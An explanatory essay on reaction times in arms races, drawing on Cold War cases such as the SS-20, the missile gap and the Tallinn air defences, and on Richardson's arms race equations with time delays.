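# Reaction times in arms races, and how third parties can lengthen them to prevent reflexive military AI buildups

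## What is a reaction time in an arms race?

An arms race is a peacetime competition in which two states, or two coalitions, keep adding to their armaments because their aims conflict or because each fears the other. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Huntington (1958) counted thirteen since 1840, from the Anglo-French rivalry in warships to the Soviet-American one in nuclear weapons. He left out buildups that were not responses to another state, such as the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s. The reaction time is the time between one state's decision to arm and its rival's decision to arm in response.

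A short reaction time can be a sign of alertness, but it can also be a sign of a reflexive buildup, in which a government arms before checking what its rival has done or whether a reply is needed. In 1909, the British government suspected Germany of building battleships faster than it had announced, and authorised four extra Dreadnoughts as a contingency. Huntington notes that the suspicion later proved groundless. A practical question is whether third parties (mediators, inspectors, lenders, suppliers and international bodies) can prevent replies of this kind. The question now also applies to military AI, which is any AI that armed forces develop or use, from decision support to autonomous weapons.

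### The SS-20 and NATO's reply

In the 1970s the Soviet Union developed the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. Flight tests began in September 1974, according to a CIA report on photographs of the Soviet test ranges. The CIA's *The SS-20* later counted nine missiles in the field at the end of 1977, 72 a year later and 144 at the end of 1979.

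NATO replied on 12 December 1979. Its ministers decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe, a mix of Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The deployments would begin in 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then (NATO 1979). It had not, and the first Pershing IIs arrived late that year. NATO made its decision five years and three months after the first Soviet test, and took nearly four more years to put a missile in place.

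The exchange breaks into three stretches of time, two of which make up the reaction time.

**Detection lag** is the time it takes a rival to learn that a state is arming. It is hard to measure for the Soviet SS-20 missile because the decision to build it has no firm date. Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, a collection of declassified American papers, wrote that nobody had yet documented the decision. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite a former Central Committee official who recalled that a handful of defence officials made it without expert advice and under considerable pressure from the missile factories. When so few people know of a decision, foreign intelligence services probably have little to find before the first test flight. Detection can be much quicker. France began ten more ironclad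 warships in the autumn of 1860, and the British learned of it by February 1861 and answered with nine of their own.

**Decision lag** is the time between learning of a rival's arming and committing to a response. NATO's decision lag over the Soviet SS-20 missile was long. In October 1977 the alliance set up a High Level Group to study its nuclear forces in Europe, and by the following spring the group had agreed on an "evolutionary upward adjustment" without saying what that was. The Carter administration was not yet persuaded that it needed to counter the SS-20. British diplomats thought the West Germans had overreacted, and the West Germans would not take new missiles unless other allies took some too. Judging by Burr's documents, concern about allied confidence seems to have taken up more of those two years than any inquiry into Soviet motives. An American interagency study of 1978 considered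 the likely effects in Moscow and warned that deploying missiles without an arms control offer could set off a "serious general down-turn in East-West relations", although its intelligence section, which estimated Soviet counter-moves, left out the wider diplomatic relationship. A long decision lag allows a careful check but doesn't guarantee one. Governments can also let that time pass because they doubt the reports, as Stanley Baldwin's did in the 1930s when it was reluctant to believe reports of the German air buildup.

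**Fielding time** runs from committing to a weapon to having it in service. It comes after the reaction time, but it largely determines how long a state can safely take to react. While NATO waited for its missiles, the Soviet force kept growing, reaching 252 SS-20s by mid-1981.

### The security dilemma

Governments need time to check because of what political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid the coasts and cut the trade of any other country with a shoreline. Two states that want only to keep what they have may therefore arm against each other, each mistaking the other's defensive measures for preparations to attack.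 The dilemma is worse when leaders don't recognize it, because a government sure of its own good intentions will conclude that anyone who objects to its weapons must be planning an attack. Something like this happened with the Soviet SS-20 missile. Soviet weapons officials regarded it as the modern replacement for older missiles already aimed at Western Europe. NATO governments regarded their own missiles as a response to it, but the Soviet leadership saw them as an escalation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Leonid Brezhnev had not believed that NATO would deploy missiles of its own. Some rivals really are aggressive, though. Jervis points out that the German fleet before 1914 really was directed against Britain, and that British leaders who treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances helped to bring on a disaster. When a government first detects a rival's buildup, it usually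 cannot tell which kind of rival it faces, and more time may help it find out.

### Time to spare

How long can a state safely wait? Two quantities settle it. Warning time is the time between learning of a rival's programme and that programme entering service. Subtract one's own fielding time and what remains is the time to spare:

*time to spare = warning time − own fielding time*

Suppose a rival starts a weapon that takes 36 months to field, and a government learns of it at month 12. The government's warning time is 24 months. If its reply takes 18 months to field, it can wait 6 months, until month 18, before committing and still have the reply in service when the rival's weapon arrives.

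Now suppose that an agreement obliges the rival to give 18 months' notice before it starts, as Argentina and Chile agreed to do in 1902. Warning time becomes 18 + 36 = 54 months, and the time to spare rises from 6 months to 36. Month 18 is still the last safe month to commit, but the other side learns about the programme 30 months earlier.

The arithmetic overstates the urgency by treating the rival's first weapon as the moment of danger. Forces usually arrive in batches, and nine SS-20s pose a much smaller threat than 252. The arithmetic also assumes that the government knows the rival will take 36 months, when it can only estimate the rival's schedule. If the rival finishes half a year early, the 6 months to spare disappear.

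The same formula gives a negative result for the SS-20. Even if Western governments had understood the tests in September 1974, they would have had a little over three years before the CIA counted nine missiles in the field, and NATO's reply took nearly four years to deliver. On those figures, the alliance could not have matched the SS-20 on time even by deciding at once. It could tolerate the delay because it had other nuclear forces in Europe and the United States, and one American official told the West Germans in 1978 that the strategic situation had "not fundamentally changed". Jervis argues more generally that states that can survive being cheated or surprised have a margin of time and error, and need not match every weapon a rival builds. People can disagree about the size of that margin. Opponents of a crash programme for the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States would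 be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but the programme's advocates expected catastrophe in that case.

### Four ways to lengthen a reaction time

"Lengthening the reaction time" can mean choosing to respond later, learning of the rival's programme earlier, slowing that programme, or shortening one's own fielding time so that waiting is safe. The last three change the time to spare, as variations on the worked example show. All figures are in months, and dates are counted from the start of the rival's programme.

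| Change to the example | Warning time | Own fielding time | Time to spare | Last safe month to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Notice 18 months before the start | 54 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Detection at month 3 | 33 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Rival's programme takes 12 months longer | 36 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| Own fielding time cut to 9 months | 24 | 9 | 15 | 27 |

**Replying later by choice** has no row because it changes none of these numbers. A government that learns of the programme at month 12 and waits a year commits at month 24 and has its reply in service at month 42, six months after the rival has the weapon. Huntington thought this position was dangerous, and more so once the state that is behind recognises it. Its late, hurried effort to catch up looks like preparation for war, and the rival has a reason to fight before it loses its new lead. His clearest cases are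 the British and French replies to German rearmament in the 1930s.

A state exposed in this way may still come to no harm. France matched or led Britain in ironclads from 1860 to 1865, but the two did not go to war, and by 1866 Britain had regained the lead with nineteen ships to thirteen. Britain could recover because its industry could outbuild France's. A state without that industrial advantage, or one whose rival's weapon could decide a war in its first months, has much less reason to rely on restraint alone.

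**Learning earlier** converts detection lag into decision lag without moving the deadline. In the example, detection at month 3 gives a government 15 months to investigate before it must commit, instead of 6, while the total reaction time can stay at 18 months. Inspection can provide this earlier warning. Jervis adds that it relieves some of the immediate worry that drives states to arm, though even a perfect inspector cannot guarantee that a rival will keep its present intentions.

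There is also a formal argument that detecting a buildup early lets both sides stop at a lower level of arms. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two equal states that decide in each period whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If conquest is tempting enough and arms are cheap enough, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1), which is one unit if an attacker needs three times the defender's force and three units if it needs one and a half times. A unit is whatever a state can build before its rival can see it and respond, so doubling that amount doubles the arsenals at which both sides feel safe. The states in the model know each other's motives, unlike real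 rivals, so this argument for earlier detection doesn't depend on misunderstanding between them.

**Slowing the rival's programme** postpones the deadline. A supplier might do this by withholding a component, or a lender by withholding money. But a government gains time to think only if the rival's programme is delayed more than its own reply. If an embargo adds 12 months to both, the rival's weapon arrives at month 48 and the reply takes 30 months. Both sides get the weapon later, but the government still has only 6 months to spare after detection, the same as without the embargo.

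**Shortening its own fielding time** lets a state wait without depending on its rival or an outsider. The British navy traditionally had a policy of this sort. It would not introduce an innovation that made its existing ships obsolete, but it would stand ready to follow if another navy did. Such a policy requires designs, yards and trained people in advance, and these may alarm the rival too. If a state can field a weapon in 9 months and its rival needs 12 to notice, the weapon could be in service before the rival knows about it. A shorter fielding time for one side therefore means less warning for the other, which is another example of the security dilemma.

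Under an arms control agreement, the corresponding quantity is the response window, the time a state has to act on a secret violation before the violator gains a decisive lead.

### Buildups and crises

The reaction times discussed here are months or years long. They are easy to confuse with those in the literature on nuclear war, which uses similar words for minutes. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) excerpts at length, is mostly about the shorter timescale. Schelling describes a force that can launch within fifteen minutes of a warning. Its owner must either fire on a signal that may be false or wait and perhaps lose the force. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, waited for confirmation that never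 came. In a crisis like that, the decision is whether to use weapons that already exist, while in a buildup it is whether to acquire them. The Second World War was slow enough that the United States could enter it with munitions that had almost all been "nonexistent" in September 1939.

The subject here is buildups, but Schelling's remedy for crises works the same way as time to spare, because forces that can survive an attack allow both sides to follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Buildups also determine how many minutes each side will have to react in a later crisis. NATO's planners valued the Pershing II partly because it could hit urgent targets such as Soviet missile sites. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Mikhail Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". NATO had taken more than two years to decide on the missiles, which the Soviets believed left Moscow almost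 no time to react.

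## Do states arm in reply to each other, and how quickly?

NATO replied to the SS-20 after the Soviet Union had already tested the missile. States often have to act on less evidence. If a government needs more time to field a weapon than it expects to have as warning, it must commit to its reply based on a forecast. In the 1960s, American officials and scientists based a general explanation of arms races, the action-reaction account, on this fact.

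Its best-known version comes from Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, he said that nuclear buildups on either side, "or even realistically potential actions", would "necessarily trigger reactions" on the other, whatever the two governments intended. Michael Krepon quotes the speech in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) and calls it "deeply conflicted", since McNamara also used it to endorse an American missile defence system. George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defence panels, put more weight on uncertainty. He argued in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (Scientific American, 1969) that nobody could curtail the race without first reducing each side's uncertainty about the other's intentions and capabilities.

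In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a 1966 budget paper, McNamara cautioned that the United States might have only about three years' warning before the Soviet Union deployed certain new weapons, such as multiple warheads, in strength. Major American weapons could take longer than that to field, so planners had to rely on estimates, and they made cautious ones. McNamara (1967) said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". But a rival's planners count the weapons a government buys, even if the threat they were bought to meet was only imagined. McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets seemed to regard American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as Americans regarded theirs, and that the Soviet Union was dispersing its new missiles in hardened silos because of this concern.

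### The naval scare of 1908–09

The extra dreadnoughts Britain authorised in 1909 are an early case of one state arming in reply to another. In the autumn of 1908 the British learned that German yards had received battleship contracts ahead of the published schedule. By the figures historians usually give, ministers told the House of Commons in March 1909 that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, rather than the 13 implied by its published programme. The government proposed four new ships at once and four more if they proved necessary, and in July it confirmed all eight. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service in the spring of 1912.

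The British were right that German shipyards had received early contracts, but wrong to infer that the ships would be finished early. A yard could hold a contract for months without finishing the ship any sooner, and the British could not tell from London whether this was happening. The government waited some months after committing to its first four ships before committing to the second four, but it still did so about three years before anyone could count the German fleet it feared.

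### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik in 1957, American politicians began to speak of a coming "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by claiming that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages from a machine". In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, it had four ICBM launch pads in 1961, when the United States had deployed almost 200 missiles. Photographs from American spy planes and, from 1960, satellites settled the question of whether the gap was real.

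McNamara took office in January 1961 with orders to measure the missile gap and close it. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that he and his deputy took three or four weeks to find that the gap was "exactly the reverse" of what people had believed. From memory, he put the American strategic force at about 6,000 warheads and the Soviet force at about 300.

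American strategic forces kept growing after this discovery, which suggests that misreading alone did not drive the buildup. Manteuffel writes that the United States did cut missile production once it knew the truth, and Whalen (1967), in *Systems of Nuclear Defense*, shows American spending on strategic forces falling from $11.2 billion in fiscal 1962 to $6.8 billion in fiscal 1966. But in December 1962, nearly two years after learning that the gap was imaginary, McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", because he did not think the country could risk having too few. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 launchers for Polaris missiles on submarines.

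Part of the explanation is that McNamara no longer based his plans on a count of Soviet missiles. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he justified his proposed forces by their ability to absorb a Soviet attack and then strike Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other installations. That requirement depended on guesses about how many American weapons would survive and how many targets there would be, and photographs of four launch pads could not settle either number. Better information probably kept the buildup smaller than it would have been if Washington had still believed in 500 Soviet missiles, but it came too late and left too many of the planners' questions open to prevent the buildup.

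### The reply to Soviet missile defences

A few years later the same satellites set off a buildup. On 18 July 1964 an American Corona satellite returned film of two unfamiliar launch sites, one outside Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and one near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. Analysts could see roads, fences and empty launch positions, but couldn't tell whether the missiles would be for shooting down aircraft or incoming warheads. The difference mattered because a defence against warheads might leave the United States unable to retaliate.

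The obvious counter was to fire more warheads than the defence could intercept. In Manteuffel's illustration, if the Soviets had 100 interceptors around Moscow, the Americans could fire 150 warheads and be sure that 50 would get through. To do this cheaply they needed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to carry several warheads to separate targets. Many American officers had disliked MIRVs because they feared that Congress or the Pentagon would use them to replace 200 missiles with 20, which an enemy could destroy more easily. The Tallinn sites gave them a reason to want 200 missiles with ten warheads each. The United States decided to deploy MIRVs in November 1964, about four months after the photographs. A few weeks later, the intelligence agencies reported that any judgement about the purpose of the Tallinn system was still "premature".

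They took about three more years to reach one. In February 1966 analysts found a photograph of what seemed to be the Tallinn missile, with a cluster of boosters and no wings, which suggested a missile defence. In August 1967 the CIA explained that a shadow had misled them. The missile had wings, so it was meant to manoeuvre in the atmosphere against aircraft, and none of the sites had the nuclear warhead storage that a missile defence of the time would have needed. The agencies' joint estimate that year, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, classed Tallinn as an anti-aircraft system, over the objections of the military intelligence chiefs. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought a role against missiles unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out, and he treated that possibility as a danger in itself. By that standard, more time to investigate would have helped only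 if it had produced proof that the system could not be used against missiles.

The Soviet Union was building a real but small missile defence around Moscow. The agencies expected 96 launchers there in 1967, and according to Manteuffel the Soviets built 64. In his 1966 memorandum McNamara had tested American forces against a much larger, nationwide defence with 4,275 reliable interceptors by fiscal 1972. He wrote that "we cannot now be sure" the Soviets would not build it, though he did not predict that they would. He recommended MIRVs for Minuteman and for Poseidon, a new submarine missile that would replace Polaris on 31 boats at a cost of $3.2 billion over five years. The Federation of American Scientists describes a declassified war plan that assigned more than 100 ICBMs and an unknown number of submarine missiles to overwhelming the Soviet defences, and the targets included the Tallinn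 sites.

American intelligence thought that the Tallinn system was itself a reply to American weapons. In their 1967 reconstruction, the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had met the American bombers of the early 1950s with radars and interceptors, and faster bombers with supersonic interceptors and more anti-aircraft missiles. When American crews practised flying low, it deployed weapons for low altitudes. When the United States armed its bombers with missiles that could be released from a distance, the Soviet Union responded with Tallinn. The United States then misread that defence and replied to it. This sequence is close to the chain that McNamara and Rathjens described, although the first links are inferences by American analysts, who had no access to the Soviet decisions.

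The MIRV decision may have been a reflexive buildup, but the timing gives some support to the people who made it. The first Tallinn units probably entered service in 1967, three years after the photographs. McNamara expected the first Poseidon missiles in 1970, more than five years after the decision to deploy MIRVs. If Tallinn had been a missile defence, the American reply would have come at least two years late, even though the government chose it within months.

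But McNamara also calculated that the forces he had already approved could devastate the Soviet Union even if the Tallinn system worked against missiles or the Soviets extended the Moscow defence to other cities, so the United States could have tolerated a late reply. In the same memorandum, he declined to order ten additional missile submarines, a new ICBM or a fleet of missile ships disguised as merchant vessels. He noted that spending about $86 million on the ships' components with the longest lead times would preserve the option to build them, while buying ten ships would require $1.4 billion. Buying such components early is one way for a government to postpone ordering a weapon while shortening the time needed to field it later.

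### Forecasts that were too low

The action-reaction account depends heavily on the claim that planners overestimate their rivals. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter examined 51 predictions from the figures that two Secretaries of Defense gave Congress each year, all about Soviet missiles and bombers whose deployment had not yet visibly begun. The Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the predicted range in 49 of the 51 cases, and more than the top of the range in 42. On average, the number of Soviet missiles grew by at least twice as much as the Secretaries had expected. The missile gap was a brief exception, and the theory that planners regularly overestimate became popular while they were in fact underestimating.

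McNamara's 1966 memorandum supports his claim. McNamara forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 600 and 695 ICBM launchers in 1968, which was already higher than the intelligence agencies' projection of between 514 and 582. The Soviet Union had 858 ICBMs by 1968, according to *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, against 1,054 American ones. McNamara's forecast and the later count may refer to different months, but a few months would not explain why even the top of his range was more than 160 too low.

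Wohlstetter's count does not contradict the Tallinn episode, because it covered offensive forces and so left out the American mistakes of the 1960s about Soviet defences. A planner can also underestimate what is likely and still overspend on what is possible. McNamara's expected figures for Soviet ICBMs were too low, but he insured against a heavy Soviet missile defence that never existed. The count therefore refutes the claim that planners habitually overestimate, but it does not show that worst-case planning was harmless.

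Wohlstetter's second objection does not depend on the count. A government that expects its rival to build more may still decide not to build more itself, because the reply may not be worth the money. McNamara refused to build a heavy missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles. Expecting a rival to do little can also encourage a buildup. In the 1950s the United States spent large sums on defending North America against bombers because it assumed it would not face Soviet ICBMs before the late 1960s.

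Later critics argue that if each side arms because the other does, a pause by one side should encourage the other to pause, and they find that American restraint did not have this effect. The American missile force levelled off in the mid-1960s, partly in the hope that Moscow would follow, but Whalen reported that Soviet production of ICBMs rose from 30 to 40 a year in 1962 to 110 to 120 a year in 1966. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a research group near Washington, recalls that opponents of missile defence had promised that American inaction would end Soviet ICBM deployments. Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President Carter and a supporter of arms control, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, make that remark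 central to their case and say they found no empirical evidence that American restraint brings restraint in return.

Two large government-sponsored histories found that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other's arming. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) describes the first, a classified study that Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe completed at the RAND Corporation in 1973. The study found that the two sides responded to each other sporadically and slowly, in ways too varied for any single model to explain. The second, a Pentagon history finished in 1981, found that replies were selective and slow. Its four historians described "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping theories of "inexorable Soviet designs" as well as action-reaction theories.

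The slowness also complicates the argument about restraint. The Soviet missiles that appeared in 1966 and 1967 came from programmes that Soviet leaders must have started years earlier, during or soon after the American buildup of the early 1960s. If they were responding to that buildup, their missiles would have been deployed just as the Americans were slowing down, and would have looked like contempt for American restraint. This is a conjecture, and it can't easily explain why the Soviet Union was still adding to its missile force a decade later, the period Brown had in mind.

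Both camps had policies to defend. McNamara was resisting a heavy missile defence, and Paul Warnke, who warned that new weapons would only bring a comparable Soviet response, became Carter's chief arms negotiator. *From the Archive* (2021), a reprinted Cold War essay, describes how critics used what it calls an incorrect theory to oppose missile defence and multiple warheads in 1968–70, and later the American MX missile. Wohlstetter, by Krepon's account, thought the United States was not competing hard enough. Trachtenberg and colleagues wrote to answer opponents of the current American nuclear modernisation. Costlow and colleagues want Washington to restore "hedging" against adverse developments as a stated purpose of its nuclear weapons, and to be ready to enlarge and diversify the arsenal as China builds up. These aims help to explain why each camp emphasises the episodes that support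 its view, though they don't make its evidence wrong.

### Reasons to arm that have little to do with the rival

If the two sides replied to each other slowly and unevenly, something else must explain much of what they built. On the Soviet side, the leading candidate is industry. Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War said the main cause of the buildup was the effort by the Military Industrial Commission, which ran weapons procurement, to keep development and production stable. A 1995 Pentagon-sponsored study cited by Trachtenberg and colleagues found that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology, but that the numbers they built depended mostly on what the factories needed. The earlier evidence about pressure from missile factories for the SS-20 fits this finding.

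American domestic politics could produce a "reply" to a threat that was years away. President Johnson approved a thin missile defence in 1967, and McNamara presented it as protection against China. Yet in a memorandum the year before, McNamara had not expected a working Chinese ICBM until the mid-1970s. His department had also estimated that the United States could deploy a defence faster than China could build a significant missile force, so the decision could have waited. The pressure to build was domestic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a missile defence, and McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system, according to the Office of the Historian. Time's *The Missing Card* describes the thin system as Johnson's middle ground between building nothing and building a defence against the Soviet Union. If an outsider had offered Washington more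 time to study Chinese intentions, that would not have eased the domestic pressure.

Technical momentum can also drive a buildup. McNamara described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in which people in many places press the government to buy more of a weapon than it needs once the weapon works. MIRVs had this appeal. McNamara recommended Poseidon partly because it was much more effective per dollar than the Polaris missile it replaced, which would have been true whatever the Soviets were building at Tallinn. That may be why the programme survived the CIA's change of mind in 1967.

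Wohlstetter doubted explanations of this kind when people used them to predict an ever-rising spiral. Armed services compete for money not only with one another but also with civilian departments and with officials whose job is to cut budgets, and large bureaucracies are more often sluggish than frantic. He pointed out that American strategic budgets and forces had trended downwards on the main measures since the mid-1950s. Still, domestic motives and reactions to a rival can work together. The officers who had doubted MIRVs before July 1964 embraced them once they could point to a Soviet missile defence, so the discovery shifted an argument already under way in Washington. If a mediator or inspector had quickly established that Tallinn was an anti-aircraft system, supporters of MIRVs would have lost their most urgent argument but kept the one about cost.

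### Why reaction times are hard to measure

Replies can be as hard to date as the decision to build the SS-20, and the same programme can look reflexive or deliberate depending on which decision the historian treats as the commitment. The reply with MIRVs could be dated to the decision of November 1964 or to McNamara's recommendation in 1966 to complete and deploy Poseidon. The first date is about four months after the Tallinn photographs, and the second is two years after them, by which time the CIA was already sceptical that Tallinn was a missile defence.

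Sometimes the order of events is unclear as well. When Argentina and Chile ordered warships at nearly the same time in 1896, each could regard its own order as the reply. Governments also prepare replies in advance. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* traces American work on decoys and similar devices to the late 1950s, with a first laboratory study under way by 1960 and a sharp acceleration in 1961, when intelligence on Soviet missile defences changed. Whalen reported that by 1967 the United States had spent more than $1 billion on warheads and devices to defeat those defences. Dating the American reaction from the Tallinn photographs would therefore leave out several years of it.

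Statistical methods that don't rely on individual dates also have trouble with timing. *Timing is Everything* (Klinenberg, Berman and Klor, 2025) examines the vector autoregression, a standard technique that predicts each side's present action from both sides' past actions, recorded at fixed intervals. It works badly if the sides wait for varying lengths of time before they respond, because the data show a zero both for a government that is still preparing its reply and for one that has decided not to reply. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor prove that the estimated reaction is then an average over all the different waiting times, plus an error term that can be large enough to reverse the sign, making retaliation look like restraint.

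Suppose a state always adds 40 new missiles when its rival adds 100, but the reply is equally likely to arrive after one, two, three or four years. Ignoring the error term, an analyst with annual data would find a reaction of about 10 missiles in each of the four years. This would look like a weak, drawn-out response to old events, even though the state replied once, with 40 missiles, each time. Klinenberg and colleagues find the same kind of illusion in a model of two petrol stations that respond only to each other's latest price.

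Intervals that are too long can hide which state moved first. If one government announces a programme in February and its rival answers in June, annual budgets record both in the same year. Spending figures also mix new weapons with pay, fuel and repairs, and the money for a weapon may be spent years after the decision to build it.

Results can also depend on what the researcher counts. Klinenberg and colleagues describe two studies of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which is a war rather than an arms race but raises the same difficulty. In 2008, Jaeger and Paserman used daily deaths and found no predictable tit-for-tat cycle. Two years later, Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher added rocket fire that killed nobody and concluded that the Palestinians did react to Israeli actions.

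Subject to those cautions, statistical studies of arms races give little support to a universal rule that states arm in reply to each other. Many estimate versions of the equations that Lewis Fry Richardson devised between the world wars, and they tend to find clearer signs of mutual reaction between India and Pakistan than in some other rivalries. In 1965, Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute saw only a "vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in US and Soviet defence spending. This counts against the idea that each side promptly matched the other's budget, but it doesn't rule out a four-month reply like the MIRV decision, because the money for Poseidon came years later and under a different heading from anything the Soviets had spent at Tallinn.

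## Does a slower reply calm an arms race?

Richardson's equations fit most military budgets poorly, but they can still show how delay affects two states that respond to each other. In the equations, the effect depends on which responses are late. If only the reply to the rival is late, a balance that would be stable without the delay remains stable, and a race that would escalate without limit still does so, but more slowly. If each government is just as late in responding to the cost of its own arms, a long enough delay makes the balance unstable.

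### Fear, burden and grievance

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker physicist who worked on the mathematics of weather. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts that he began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. For two countries, A and B, with arms *x* and *y*, they are:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

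*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

The left side of the top line is the rate at which A's arms grow. Fear of the rival raises that rate by *k* for every unit of arms B has. The burden of A's own arms, in expense and fatigue, lowers it by *a* for every unit A has. Grievance, *g*, adds a constant amount. The bottom line is the same for B, with *l*, *b* and *h* in place of *k*, *a* and *g*. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described *g* and *h* as feelings about the treaty situation rather than about arms, so they can be negative if a country is content. The other four constants are positive rates per year.

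Suppose the burden coefficients *a* and *b* are 0.5, the fear coefficients *k* and *l* are 0.3, and the grievance terms *g* and *h* are 10. If each country has 50 units of arms, fear adds 15 units a year, grievance adds 10 and the burden removes 25, so nothing changes. If each has 60, its arms fall by 2 units a year, and if each has 40, they rise by 2, so both countries settle at 50.

To see why they settle, suppose A permanently adds one unit. B then builds until its extra burden offsets its extra fear, which takes *l*/*b* = 0.6 of a unit. A responds with 0.6 of that, or 0.36 of a unit. Each full round is *kl*/*ab* times the size of the previous one, so the rounds shrink toward a stable balance only if *ab* > *kl*. If *kl* > *ab*, they grow. Grievance affects how many arms the countries have when they settle, but not whether they settle.

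So two contented countries can still race. With *a* = *b* = 0.2, *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = −15, there is again a balance at 50, but it is a tipping point. The countries' arms dwindle if both have slightly less than 50 and grow without limit if both have slightly more. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of Florida State University lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness". This view is close to Jervis's security dilemma.

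Richardson thought that Europe had passed a tipping point of this kind before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the points lay very close to a straight line, though there were only four of them. The line had a slope of 0.73 per year, and the increase fell to zero at a total of about £195 million. He treated trade as a sign of goodwill between the alliances, and concluded that their goodwill would have offset £195 million of arms spending but not the £199 million they spent in 1909.

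### When every response is late

In Richardson's equations each country reacts at once. Walter Hill, a political scientist at MIT, added a time lag. Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, made each government respond to the arms of some years earlier, both its rival's and its own. If the delay is *τ* years, the equation for A becomes:

*dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g*

Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, proved that when *ab* exceeds *kl*, the balance survives only if the delay is shorter than:

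*τ\* = π × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] ÷ [4(ab − kl)]*

They also found a mistake in Hill's conditions, which allowed a delay three times as long as the correct limit. With *a* = *b* = 0.5 and *k* = *l* = 0.3, *ab* − *kl* is 0.16 and the square root is 0.6, so the limit is 0.4π ÷ 0.64, or about 1.96 years. Hill's conditions would give 5.89 years. Someone relying on them would have thought a four-year delay was safe, though it was about twice the correct limit.

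The balance fails because each country keeps correcting an imbalance that no longer exists. Suppose grievance is 10 again, the delay is two years, just over the limit, and for the past two years A has had 60 units and B 40. A's burden outweighs its fear of a weaker rival, so A disarms by 8 units a year, while B arms by 8. Both continue at that rate for two years because they are responding to old figures. By then A has 44 units and B has 56, so they have passed the balance and B is ahead. A little over three years after the start, A has 39 and B has 61, a wider gap than the original one, and they begin to swing back.

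When the two countries have the same constants, the formula for the limit is much simpler. The gap between them shrinks at a rate of *a* + *k* times its size *τ* years ago. *Asymptotic stability for linear differential system with delay in diagonal terms* (Hara, 2006) gives the standard result for an equation of this form: the gap dies away only if (*a* + *k*)*τ* is less than π/2. With *a* + *k* equal to 0.8, the limit on *τ* is again 1.96 years. A stronger response to one's own burden therefore shortens the delay at which the balance becomes unstable, even though the same response keeps the balance stable when there is no delay.

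Faria and Martynyuk conclude that two countries cannot have peace, even if both want it, once the delay in replying to each other is long enough. They count intelligence work, parliamentary debates and factory construction as parts of that delay. If their conclusion were generally true, outsiders who gave rivals more time to reply could be making things worse.

But the instability that appears at the threshold is a swing in which one country's arms rise while the other's fall, rather than an endless buildup by both. In the example, the combined total still returns to 100 unless the delay exceeds about 7.9 years. The swings grow very slowly just above the threshold, but with a three-year delay they would double in size about every seven years. They could still be dangerous, because each country would repeatedly fall behind and then hurry to catch up, which Huntington thought could tempt the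 country in the lead to fight.

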